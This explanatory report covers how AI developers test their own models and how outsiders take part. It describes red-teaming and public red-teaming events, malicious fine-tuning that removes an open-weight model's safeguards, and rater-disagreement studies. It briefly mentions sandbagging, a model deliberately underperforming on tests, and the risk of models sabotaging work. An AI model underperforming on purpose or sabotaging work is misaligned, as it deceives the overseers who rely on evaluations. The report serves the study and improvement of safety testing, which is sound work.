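# Outside participation in designing AI developers' internal safety evaluations and data collection

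## How developers test their own models, and where outsiders can take part

AI developers are companies that train large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before a developer releases a model, its staff test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for bad behaviour such as lying to users. Tests that a developer runs on its own systems in this way are called internal safety evaluations. The testers typically put a series of questions or scenarios to the model and analyse the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the results can lead the company to add safeguards or postpone the release.

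Developers do most of this testing themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It acknowledges in its system card, the report on test results that developers often publish with a new model, that it ran most of its evaluations of them in-house. No law obliges developers to involve outsiders, though the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers do so. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence, complaining at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside participation would give people not employed by the developer a say in how it designs its tests and which records it keeps.

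### One evaluation, from the choice of harm to the published result

Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1 for help with biological weapons is a convenient case to follow, because the company described it at length.

Developers choose which dangers to test for, such as biological weapons, and list them in a standing policy called a safety framework. They revise these lists over time. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion, choosing to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. It also added "research categories" for further study, including nuclear and radiological risks and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

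The next step is to write a threat model, which describes who would do the harm and how. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, get significant help from the model in making and using a known type of weapon. In CB-2, a well-resourced team develops a new type of weapon, using the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. A model could be dangerous under CB-1 but useless under CB-2, so each needs its own tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, asks developers to state the type of actor, the route of misuse and the ability of concern for every such test. Outsiders may have no part in this step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for third-party validation of its risk models because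 the company had promised only to involve external parties "where appropriate".

A threat model is too broad to test directly, so testers have to break it into tasks. For CB-1, Anthropic used two long virology exercises it developed with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science, a virology quiz with images, and a test of whether the model can get DNA orders past synthesis companies' screening. For CB-2, it worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two tasks in predicting and designing biological sequences. It also held sessions in which people worked with the model directly. Cost also affects the choice of tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, reports only automated tests and no sessions with experts, and gives as the reason that Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier.

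When people test a model, they may rate the results themselves or leave that to others. Anthropic brought in specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence, along with non-experts, for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find faults. The specialists then scored the scenarios they had developed with the model. The scale for uplift, meaning the help a model adds, ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist gave it 0. In an earlier Anthropic trial, summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), participants did not rate their own work. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for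 acquiring a bioweapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed.

Developers also decide how hard to push the model. A model that refuses every request looks harmless, so Anthropic's red-teamers mostly worked with a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes it refuse. In Dyno's RNA design task, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use. It improved on every measure in a second version of the task, which gave it 24 hours and the reports of eight earlier attempts by another model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that testers match their effort to the attacker they have in mind and register that match beforehand. A study that gives its participants too little time can underestimate what a real adversary would achieve. AI Lab Watch's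 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound.

A test score means little until someone has said which score is worrying. Anthropic set 0.80 as the mark of notable ability on the long virology exercises, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the quiz, the mark was the human experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Each of these marks applies to a single test. A threshold in the stronger sense is the result at which a developer says it will add safeguards, delay or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, High and Critical. The company commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model.

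Developers must use judgement to decide whether a model's test scores mean it has crossed a threshold. Mythos 5.1 passed the marks on both the virology exercises and the quiz, but Anthropic concluded only that the model may have CB-1 abilities, and chose to treat it as if it did. The company decided that the model fell short of CB-2, even though it matched top human performers on the RNA task. Anthropic considers that task a necessary but insufficient indicator, and based its decision on other weaknesses, such as few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. It also had doubts about the automatic grading of the DNA-screening test, which can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination for Sonnet 5. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory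 Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

The last step is deciding what to publish. In response to a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI wrote that it publishes excerpts from outside evaluators' reports by mutual agreement but has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, less often, a risk report, which is a written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous all its models are. It removes confidential passages from the risk report before publishing it.

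### The records behind a safety claim

Every step of that chain draws on safety data, the records a developer bases its claims on. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) drew on capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring data and prior experience. A developer may hold transcripts of what a model did in each test, the ratings people gave it, logs of how customers use it, records of incidents, and surveys of its staff.

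An outsider with access to a model can produce new transcripts and ratings, but only the developer can collect the other records. Anthropic (2026) could describe cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 because it monitors its own service. Outsiders cannot collect staff surveys either, and a developer's conclusions can depend heavily on them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of most of its tests for autonomous work by February 2026, so the company based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

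A company can hold records of a failure without examining them. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses the company's account of incidents during its evaluations. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Gaps in safeguards can also be hard to see from outside. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not run its filters for blocking bioweapons help on about 133 million conversations between contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessors typically cannot see a company's internal processes, its measures against abuse of its platform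 or the AI systems it uses only in-house. This makes it hard for them to notice when a record they need does not exist.

### Design, audit and testing from outside

The staff survey illustrates how helping to design an evaluation differs from auditing it. Someone involved in the design would have decided, before the survey went out, how many employees to ask and how to word the questions. An auditor receives the finished answers and judges whether they support the conclusion. METR (2026) audited the survey and found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. It also recommended a larger sample and finer answer options for the future. An audit can influence the next design through such recommendations, but it can't supply the answers of employees who were never surveyed.

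Any outside researcher with an account can test a released product, and this kind of testing scales more easily than work that needs confidential information. But it happens after release, and researchers test the model with its safeguards on.

OpenAI sorts its work with outsiders into three forms. Independent evaluators test a model for dangers such as cyberattacks or scheming. Methodology reviewers criticise how OpenAI measures and interprets risk, without running the tests. Subject experts try the model on tasks from their field and report what they think of it. Methodology review bears most directly on evaluation design, if it comes early enough for the developer to change something. Some outsiders now work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's.

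Anthropic hires workers through data platforms to compare answers and attack its models. Unless someone asks these workers what a test should look for, they carry out the company's existing design and have no say in it.

### Who the outsiders are, and how much say they have

Independent experts, such as the staff of SecureBio or METR, take part because of what they know, and affected groups because a system's failures would harm them in particular. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI laboratories, describes a broad definition of participation that includes everyone a system affects, especially those whose disadvantages it could deepen. Such a group is easy to identify for Anthropic's tests of how a model responds to users with eating disorders, but a pandemic would affect everyone, so the category is less useful there. Citizen representatives speak for the general public and don't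 claim technical expertise. They often sit on citizens' panels, whose members are usually chosen by lot.

People can belong to more than one of these groups, and a developer may recruit for several qualities at once. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. This widened the range of people probing the model, but we can't tell from these figures alone whether any of them helped choose what to probe for.

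For that one needs a measure of influence. The usual starting point is Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which she published in 1969 with city planning in mind. Its eight rungs, as *The Right to AI* (2025) sets them out, climb from manipulation, through token forms such as consultation, to citizen control, and AI developers rarely let users past consultation. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) makes do with four levels, which suit safety tests well:

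- **Informed.** Outsiders learn which threshold the developer has set.
- **Consulted.** They comment on a draft, and the developer may ignore them.
- **Designing jointly.** They write the tasks or the scoring rubric together with the staff and share in the choice of focus.
- **Deciding.** Their ruling binds the company, for instance on which score should hold up a release.

The framework places citizens' juries and assemblies at the top level, but a company that can decline a panel's recommendations has only consulted it. The same outsider can also participate at different levels in different decisions. SecureBio helped build the virology exercises, which is joint design. The DNA-screening test is also SecureBio's, but Anthropic has announced that it intends to drop the test from future system cards.

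### Arguments for outside participation

Staff can search thoroughly for the harms they have thought of, and automated tools make that search faster. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that finding kinds of harm nobody has yet catalogued is a separate activity, and recommends the lasting involvement of evaluators from outside the developers' own circles. It compares this with the inclusion of women in drug trials, which took a mandate because goodwill had not been enough. The US Food and Drug Administration made their inclusion a standing expectation in 1993. Developers accept part of this reasoning, and OpenAI says it uses outside testing partly to protect against blind spots.

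Another argument is that the public should have a say over the risks it bears. Anthropic puts the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 under CB-1 at "low, but still not negligible", and it released the model. Virologists can help estimate that risk, but whether it is acceptable is a question of values, and the people who would suffer the catastrophe had no part in answering it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that designers of AI in public spaces build value judgements into technical choices, such as what gets labelled "safety", so people need to take part early, while those choices are still open.

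The remaining reason to involve outsiders is trust. A company may run an excellent test and still persuade nobody, because it has an interest in the result. Trust here depends on perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that the right people run a process and run it fairly, whether or not its results are correct. This would be a reason to involve outsiders even if they never found a fault that the staff had missed. OpenAI cites trust as a reason both for its external testing and for engaging experts under its framework.

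### Objections

One objection to outside participation is that safety tests are technical, and participants who cannot follow them may add noise or simply defer to the staff. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), though sympathetic to participation, calls keeping people informed a perennial challenge. Anthropic observed in its red-teaming that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Experts are also scarce. NPR reports one estimate that the field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. People with the right skills have often had previous contact with the companies.

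A second difficulty is that developers release models in quick succession, and outsiders already struggle to keep up. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Joint design would have to begin even earlier, and lay participants would first need time to learn the subject.

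Secrecy is another obstacle to outside participation. To judge a model's risks, an assessor may need information that the company regards as crucial intellectual property, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Even the METR staff with employee-level access at Anthropic are not allowed to see customer data or the model's architecture. Some secrecy protects the tests themselves. Dyno has never published the sequences in its tasks, so Anthropic is confident that they were not in any model's training data, and each additional person who handles such material increases the risk of a leak. In biology, a leak could do more harm than spoiling a test, because the material may be useful to an attacker.

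## Who probes and who rates changes what a test finds

The three chemists who scored Mythos 5.1 disagreed so much that, if Anthropic had hired only one, the result would have depended on which one.

Three people are too few to show why testers disagree. In much larger studies of more everyday harms, such as hate speech, stereotypes and bad advice, researchers have given the same AI outputs to people of different backgrounds and compared their judgments. Google staff carried out most of these studies, so a developer produced much of the evidence that a developer's choice of raters matters.

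### The same outputs, different verdicts

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the more closely studied set, the researchers asked 123 people in the United States, spread across genders, age groups and ethnicities, to rate all 350 conversations. Most such tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, 36,400 verdicts remained, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and the rest "unsure".

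In-house trust and safety experts had judged the same conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of all the conversations, the experts' verdict was unsafe and the crowd's was safe, while the reverse was true in only 4%. A developer that replaced its experts with a majority vote of this diverse crowd would have concluded that the chatbot was safer than the experts found it.

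A majority can also hide a split between groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 safe. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. If a test used only three raters, a majority would call the conversation unsafe about 29% of the time if they were drawn at random from those White raters, and about 79% of the time if they were drawn from the Black raters.

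That conversation is an extreme case. Homan and colleagues later analysed both DICES sets together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, using a statistical model that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either sex. Age also mattered, though the paper is inconsistent about whether older or younger raters were stricter. A developer that balances its raters by race and by gender separately could still have very few people from the groups that differ most.

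Raters disagree about images too. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people, in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to rate how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. The average differences between groups were small. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest.

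Small average differences between groups of raters can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary tests by repeatedly drawing one panel of five raters from a single group and another from everybody else, then averaging each panel's scores. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the other panels passed. The researchers had picked images that trained raters had disagreed on, so the share would probably be lower for a model's ordinary output.

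### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some raters are careless, and random clicking adds disagreement without adding a perspective. Agreement in both datasets is low. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. For the images it was 0.24, even after Rastogi and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives the same figure for the DICES conversations, where raters' demographics predicted their verdicts only weakly.

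No single figure shows how much of the disagreement between raters is noise. The simplest model that Homan and colleagues fitted, which used only the identities of the rater and the conversation, accounted for about 59% of the variation in verdicts, because some raters are stricter than others and some conversations are worse. The remaining variation mixes carelessness with real differences of opinion about particular conversations. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs from errors and the effects of badly designed tasks.

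In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) make some progress on this without asking raters to explain their verdicts. They break each conversation into simple features, such as whether the user asks for advice or the chatbot changes the subject. They then look for a short set of rules that reproduces one rater's verdicts from these features, and compare it with the rules that reproduce the experts' verdicts.

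Researchers found three causes of disagreement among raters in the DICES data. Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would reduce this mistake. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a bad remark, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't settle whether that was acceptable, so somebody has to decide. Finally, some groups seemed to hold different standards. Raters with a college education flagged a reply that suggested tea for a cough, while those with a high school education or less passed it. A majority vote treats all three kinds of disagreement alike, and Oesterling and colleagues found that it erased objections from most of the demographic groups.

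A developer can't solve this by hiring one member of each group, because people within a group differ too. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, warns that group identity does not consistently predict how an individual will rate.

Replacing people with a language model, as developers often do to save money, doesn't help either. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label the same material, and any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of it. Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to rate images as a member of a given demographic group would. This raised the correlation between its scores and that group's from 0.02 to about 0.23, which is still weak. A larger model might do better.

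### When the raters belong to the group under attack

For some harms, a developer might choose raters from the people whom the harm affects. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 people attacked one of the company's models and produced 8,360 dialogues. Software assembled each attacker's instructions from a rule in the company's content policy to break, a level of aggression, a type of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The attackers chose the topic and decided when to stop.

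Two other people then rated each dialogue on a four-point scale and gave their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both sets of reasons and gave another rating. Medical professionals rated the medical dialogues, and fact-checkers rated those on public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the raters normally belonged to the group being attacked, but Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from people outside the group for comparison.

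Members of the targeted group found that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that chance could explain. (The paper gives the outsiders' rate for the two rules together as 30% in one place and 39% in another.) Members objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to pass a dialogue, but also more likely to object when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark.

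Weidinger and colleagues compared attacks on a group by its own members with an equal number by outsiders, and found no significant difference in how often they succeeded. The evidence that a tester's identity matters is therefore stronger for rating than for probing.

Matching raters to the target doesn't always produce a stricter test either. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings by members of the group that the content targets with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders gave higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, so a developer that matched its raters to these groups would report fewer faults. That result would be more accurate if, as Weidinger and colleagues think, the targeted group has the better claim to define the offence.

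### A pass and a fail from the same answers

The mix of raters could decide whether a chatbot passes a safety test. Suppose a developer will release a chatbot only if raters flag no more than 10% of its answers as unsafe. One group of raters flags 8% of the answers, and another flags 14% of the same answers. If the first group supplies 80% of the ratings and the second 20%, the overall rate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 14% = 9.2%, and the chatbot passes. If each group supplies half, the rate is 11%, and the same chatbot fails. It fails whenever the stricter group supplies more than a third of the ratings.

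The gap of six percentage points in this example is smaller than the one Weidinger and colleagues found for hate speech. However, the studies above measured verdicts on outputs, and none tracked whether a difference between raters affected a release decision. A gap of this size matters only when the result is close to the limit. With a limit of 15%, the invented chatbot would pass no matter who rated it.

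If the developer collected 1,000 independent ratings from the 80–20 pool, sampling error alone would push the rate above 10% nearly one time in five. Collecting more ratings would shrink that error, but the developer would still have to decide on the right mix of raters. The pool could match the population of a country, the users of the product or the people most exposed to the harm. That choice is a question of values, which panels of citizens could deliberate on.

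The developer can take some precautions without answering that question. It can choose the mix of raters before it sees any results, so that it can't pick whichever mix produces a pass. It can also publish the 8% and the 14% separately, so that readers can apply a different mix. To do that, it must have recorded who the raters were, as Homan and colleagues recommend.

### Public red-teaming

Researchers recruited the raters and attackers in the studies described so far, but public red-teaming events let volunteers attack a model. The best known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, the world's largest annual computer security conference, after the White House announced that leading language model developers would take part. Experts had defined the categories of fault, and participants competed to find examples.

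Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of dialogues into 20 topics. The dialogues came from DEF CON, their own study (STAR), an earlier Anthropic exercise, and ordinary chatbot users who had flagged bad behavior. At DEF CON, people mostly asked models about their training, which led to refusals, or tried to get passwords and personal data. Attackers in STAR mostly tried to elicit racial and gender bias, as their instructions required.

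The largest topic in the users' complaints, advice and recommendations, made up 30% of the flagged dialogues but at most 1.3% of any red-teaming sample. Differences in writing style may have affected the sorting by topic, but a gap this large suggests that people who set out to break a model neglect much of what goes wrong in daily use. It is unclear whether any developer changed its own tests because of DEF CON.

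Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge that began in July 2023, asked the public for prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. It gathered more than 6,000 examples, and Rastogi and colleagues took their 1,000 images from them. In this case the public's attacks did become material for a later evaluation, though the researchers decided which images to keep and what to ask about them. In February 2024, participants at an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, attacked models and also tried them out for uses in Black life. One participant thought that most people in the room were beginners and that the event had given them too much at once.

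*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's organisation, helped run in late 2024. One was a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. NIST's programme had defined three scenarios, in which participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers.

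The organisers then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise in October 2024, held alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. The other organiser was a US government body that the paper does not name. Four owners of AI models or applications had applied to have their products tested. The team looked for faults in six categories taken from a NIST list of AI risks, and also had to judge how useful those categories were for red-teaming.

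In the third exercise, Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority to look for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for the organisers, consider all three exercises a success. But they don't say how many faults the participants found or name any developer that changed a test afterwards. The only consequence they mention is that the Singapore exercise supplied data for building benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and helped identify areas that the government is now working on.

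### Supplying test data and designing the test

Volunteers at such events do a lot of work for the organisers. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events. They found that most exercises follow the same routine: organisers invite a group to provoke bad behaviour from a model, then use the results to correct that model and test later ones. They ask whether the public has become "a resource being used", and object that people are confined to evaluating systems companies have already built when they could be helping to shape systems still in development.

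Some participants have similar doubts. One student worried that these events make companies look good while the companies collect valuable data from people who may not realise what they are giving away. In return, participants learn how models fail and meet others who care about the subject. Singh and colleagues count this public education as a benefit, but it does not give participants a say in the test.

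Several choices determine a result: which harms to look for, what counts as a fault, how to word the question, who rates, how to combine the verdicts and where to set the limit. In STAR, the rules came from Google's content policy, and Weidinger and colleagues decided how to settle disagreements. In the NIST pilot, the organisers supplied the scenarios. Participants supplied attacks and verdicts. Only the CAMLIS team could comment on part of the design, because it assessed the risk categories. That counts as consultation, the second of the four levels of influence described earlier.

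The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. When Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful other people would find an image, rather than how harmful they found it themselves, the chance that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater fell from 0.57 to 0.53. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of image ratings, finds that the gap between people's answers about themselves and about others differs between men and women. A developer could recruit a diverse pool of raters and still lose much of the difference between groups by asking how other people would react.

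Kennedy and colleagues defend public red-teaming for what it can find, arguing that in-house teams often lack diversity and favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name. This is a good reason to recruit widely, and an even better one to let recruits help write the categories. If recruits know of harms that the staff have missed, a task that accepts only breaches of the staff's existing rules will discourage them from reporting those harms.

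Looser instructions are not enough to fix this. Weidinger and colleagues found that more open-ended exercises covered no more ground than their own tightly scripted one, because people left to themselves cluster around certain kinds of attack. Involving outsiders in writing the script would probably help more. For example, Weidinger and colleagues note that their instructions could name castes instead of races. People who live with caste discrimination would know which groups and insults to include.

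Free-text comments are an easier way for raters to influence later tests. The raters of the 1,000 images left 5,372 comments explaining what they saw. Comments like these can alert a developer to a harm that its form doesn't list, if someone reads them and has the authority to change the form.

### Which harms a broader pool helps to find

The best evidence that broad recruitment finds faults specialists miss concerns bias. Rastogi and colleagues compared their diverse raters with people trained in safety policy and with two automatic filters. The trained raters and both filters all passed 307 of the 450 bias images, compared with 115 of the 300 sexually explicit images and 87 of the 250 violent ones. Judged against the diverse raters' verdicts, the trained raters and filters missed many harmful bias images, while the trained raters did better on sexual and violent images. Nobody recorded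 the trained raters' backgrounds, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from their training and how much from their backgrounds.

The same reasoning applies to languages and local customs, as in the Singapore exercise. A test team that doesn't speak a language is unlikely to recognise an insult in it, however much its members know about AI.

The case is weaker where the verdict depends on specialist facts. An ordinary user can report that medical advice was confusing or frightening but may not notice that the dose was wrong, which is why Weidinger and colleagues gave medical dialogues to medical professionals. In the DICES results, a large and varied crowd passed many conversations that experts had marked as unsafe, so we shouldn't assume that such a crowd will catch whatever experts catch. But those experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may simply have applied them more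 strictly.

Recruiting raters broadly adds very little to the judging of weapons risks, because a lay rater can't tell from experience whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. The public exercises have mostly dealt with other things, such as film spoilers and impossible travel plans. Anyone can recognise these, but neither would lead a developer to hold back a model under its safety framework.

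Lay people are still useful as subjects in weapons tests. Anthropic's CB-1 threat model is about people with basic technical training, so a test has to show what such people can do with the model. In the company's earlier trial, the contractors who drafted bioweapon plans were the subjects, and Deloitte graded the plans.

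## Outside experts reviewing a developer's methods

Many of the experts who can judge whether a weapons test is well designed work outside the developers. METR, the nonprofit that audited Anthropic's staff survey, has published several reviews of developers' methods and risk reports since October 2025. The reviews include METR's recommendations and some of what the companies did about them.

### How METR's advice entered the gpt-oss tests

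OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download and retrain it. An attacker can train away its built-in safeguards, and OpenAI can't take the model back. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tried to determine, among other things, whether someone could retrain the model to reach the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

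OpenAI's staff tested this by acting as an attacker would. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make a model as dangerous as possible. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

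A reassuring result would mean little if OpenAI's staff were poor attackers. METR (2025) and other outside reviewers looked for weaknesses in the method. OpenAI sent them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial run on an existing model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. They gave their advice before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI could still change the experiments.

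OpenAI restricted what the reviewers could propose. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, and it had to help draw out the model's dangerous abilities or add a test. It also had to be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. In an earlier version of the guidelines, OpenAI had also invited advice on safeguards. The review didn't cover the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

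METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts' scores on all of the company's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. METR reasoned that ProtocolQA might therefore determine whether a model counted as High, so a flaw in the test could change the classification.

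| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives sound results | Reran all models on a corrected version, because an earlier one had overstated performance |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had deliberately put errors |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change when the model gets more computing power at test time | Published this for one test |
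| State what computing power, skill and data a low-resource attacker would have | Defined the attacker in the published paper |
| Report how often the model refuses, before and after retraining | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for calling a model High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

Correcting ProtocolQA removed an error that had made models look more capable, while the added protocols gave gpt-oss-120b a better chance of a high score. The refusal data help distinguish refusals, which an attacker can train away, from a lack of ability.

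OpenAI said that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered the recommendation on criteria only partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other 11. The company adopted five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities and two of the six on additional tests. It told METR why it had declined the rest, and its model card (much like a system card) goes through the decisions. This is still consultation on the scale of influence described earlier, but the company had to account for its choices to its advisers.

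### What METR could not check

METR urgently asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding what the scores mean. OpenAI answered that it uses a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Preregistration means writing down the rule before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust the rule to fit them. OpenAI didn't share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

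An outsider therefore can't tell how close gpt-oss-120b came to High, or whether OpenAI followed its own rule. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds and leave them unchanged between models. Where new tests make that impractical, it suggests that developers share each update with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that relies on it.

The review also didn't cover part of the threat model. OpenAI had defined an attacker with limited resources and didn't ask the reviewers to consider cases like METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work, then releases the weights for others to build on. Such a company could make the model more dangerous without meaning to.

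METR used the published paper to judge how OpenAI had responded to its advice. METR's own account originally compared the paper with the earlier draft when discussing the criteria, but METR removed the comparison at OpenAI's request because OpenAI treats pre-release drafts as confidential.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this retraining. METR reviewed the method, but in its summary it does not state whether it agreed with that conclusion.

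### Questions that changed a risk report

Reviewers can also start from a developer's argument and ask which facts it depends on and whether anybody has checked them. METR did this with Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both already in use, posed very little risk of taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe.

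METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of exchanges with Anthropic. Anthropic shared the full draft, an internal team's critique of it, and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

Near the start, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked the company to confirm or deny each one, with a short explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that METR had good enough access to the model to get about the same performance Anthropic's staff had seen. A developer can leave an awkward fact out of a report without lying, but that is harder when someone asks about it directly. METR also asked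 Anthropic to show the answers to its employees, who might notice a mistake.

The checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Developers often look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. If training rewards or punishes what the model writes there, the text may become a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked further and found that it might not have been. Anthropic later published information on this in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5.

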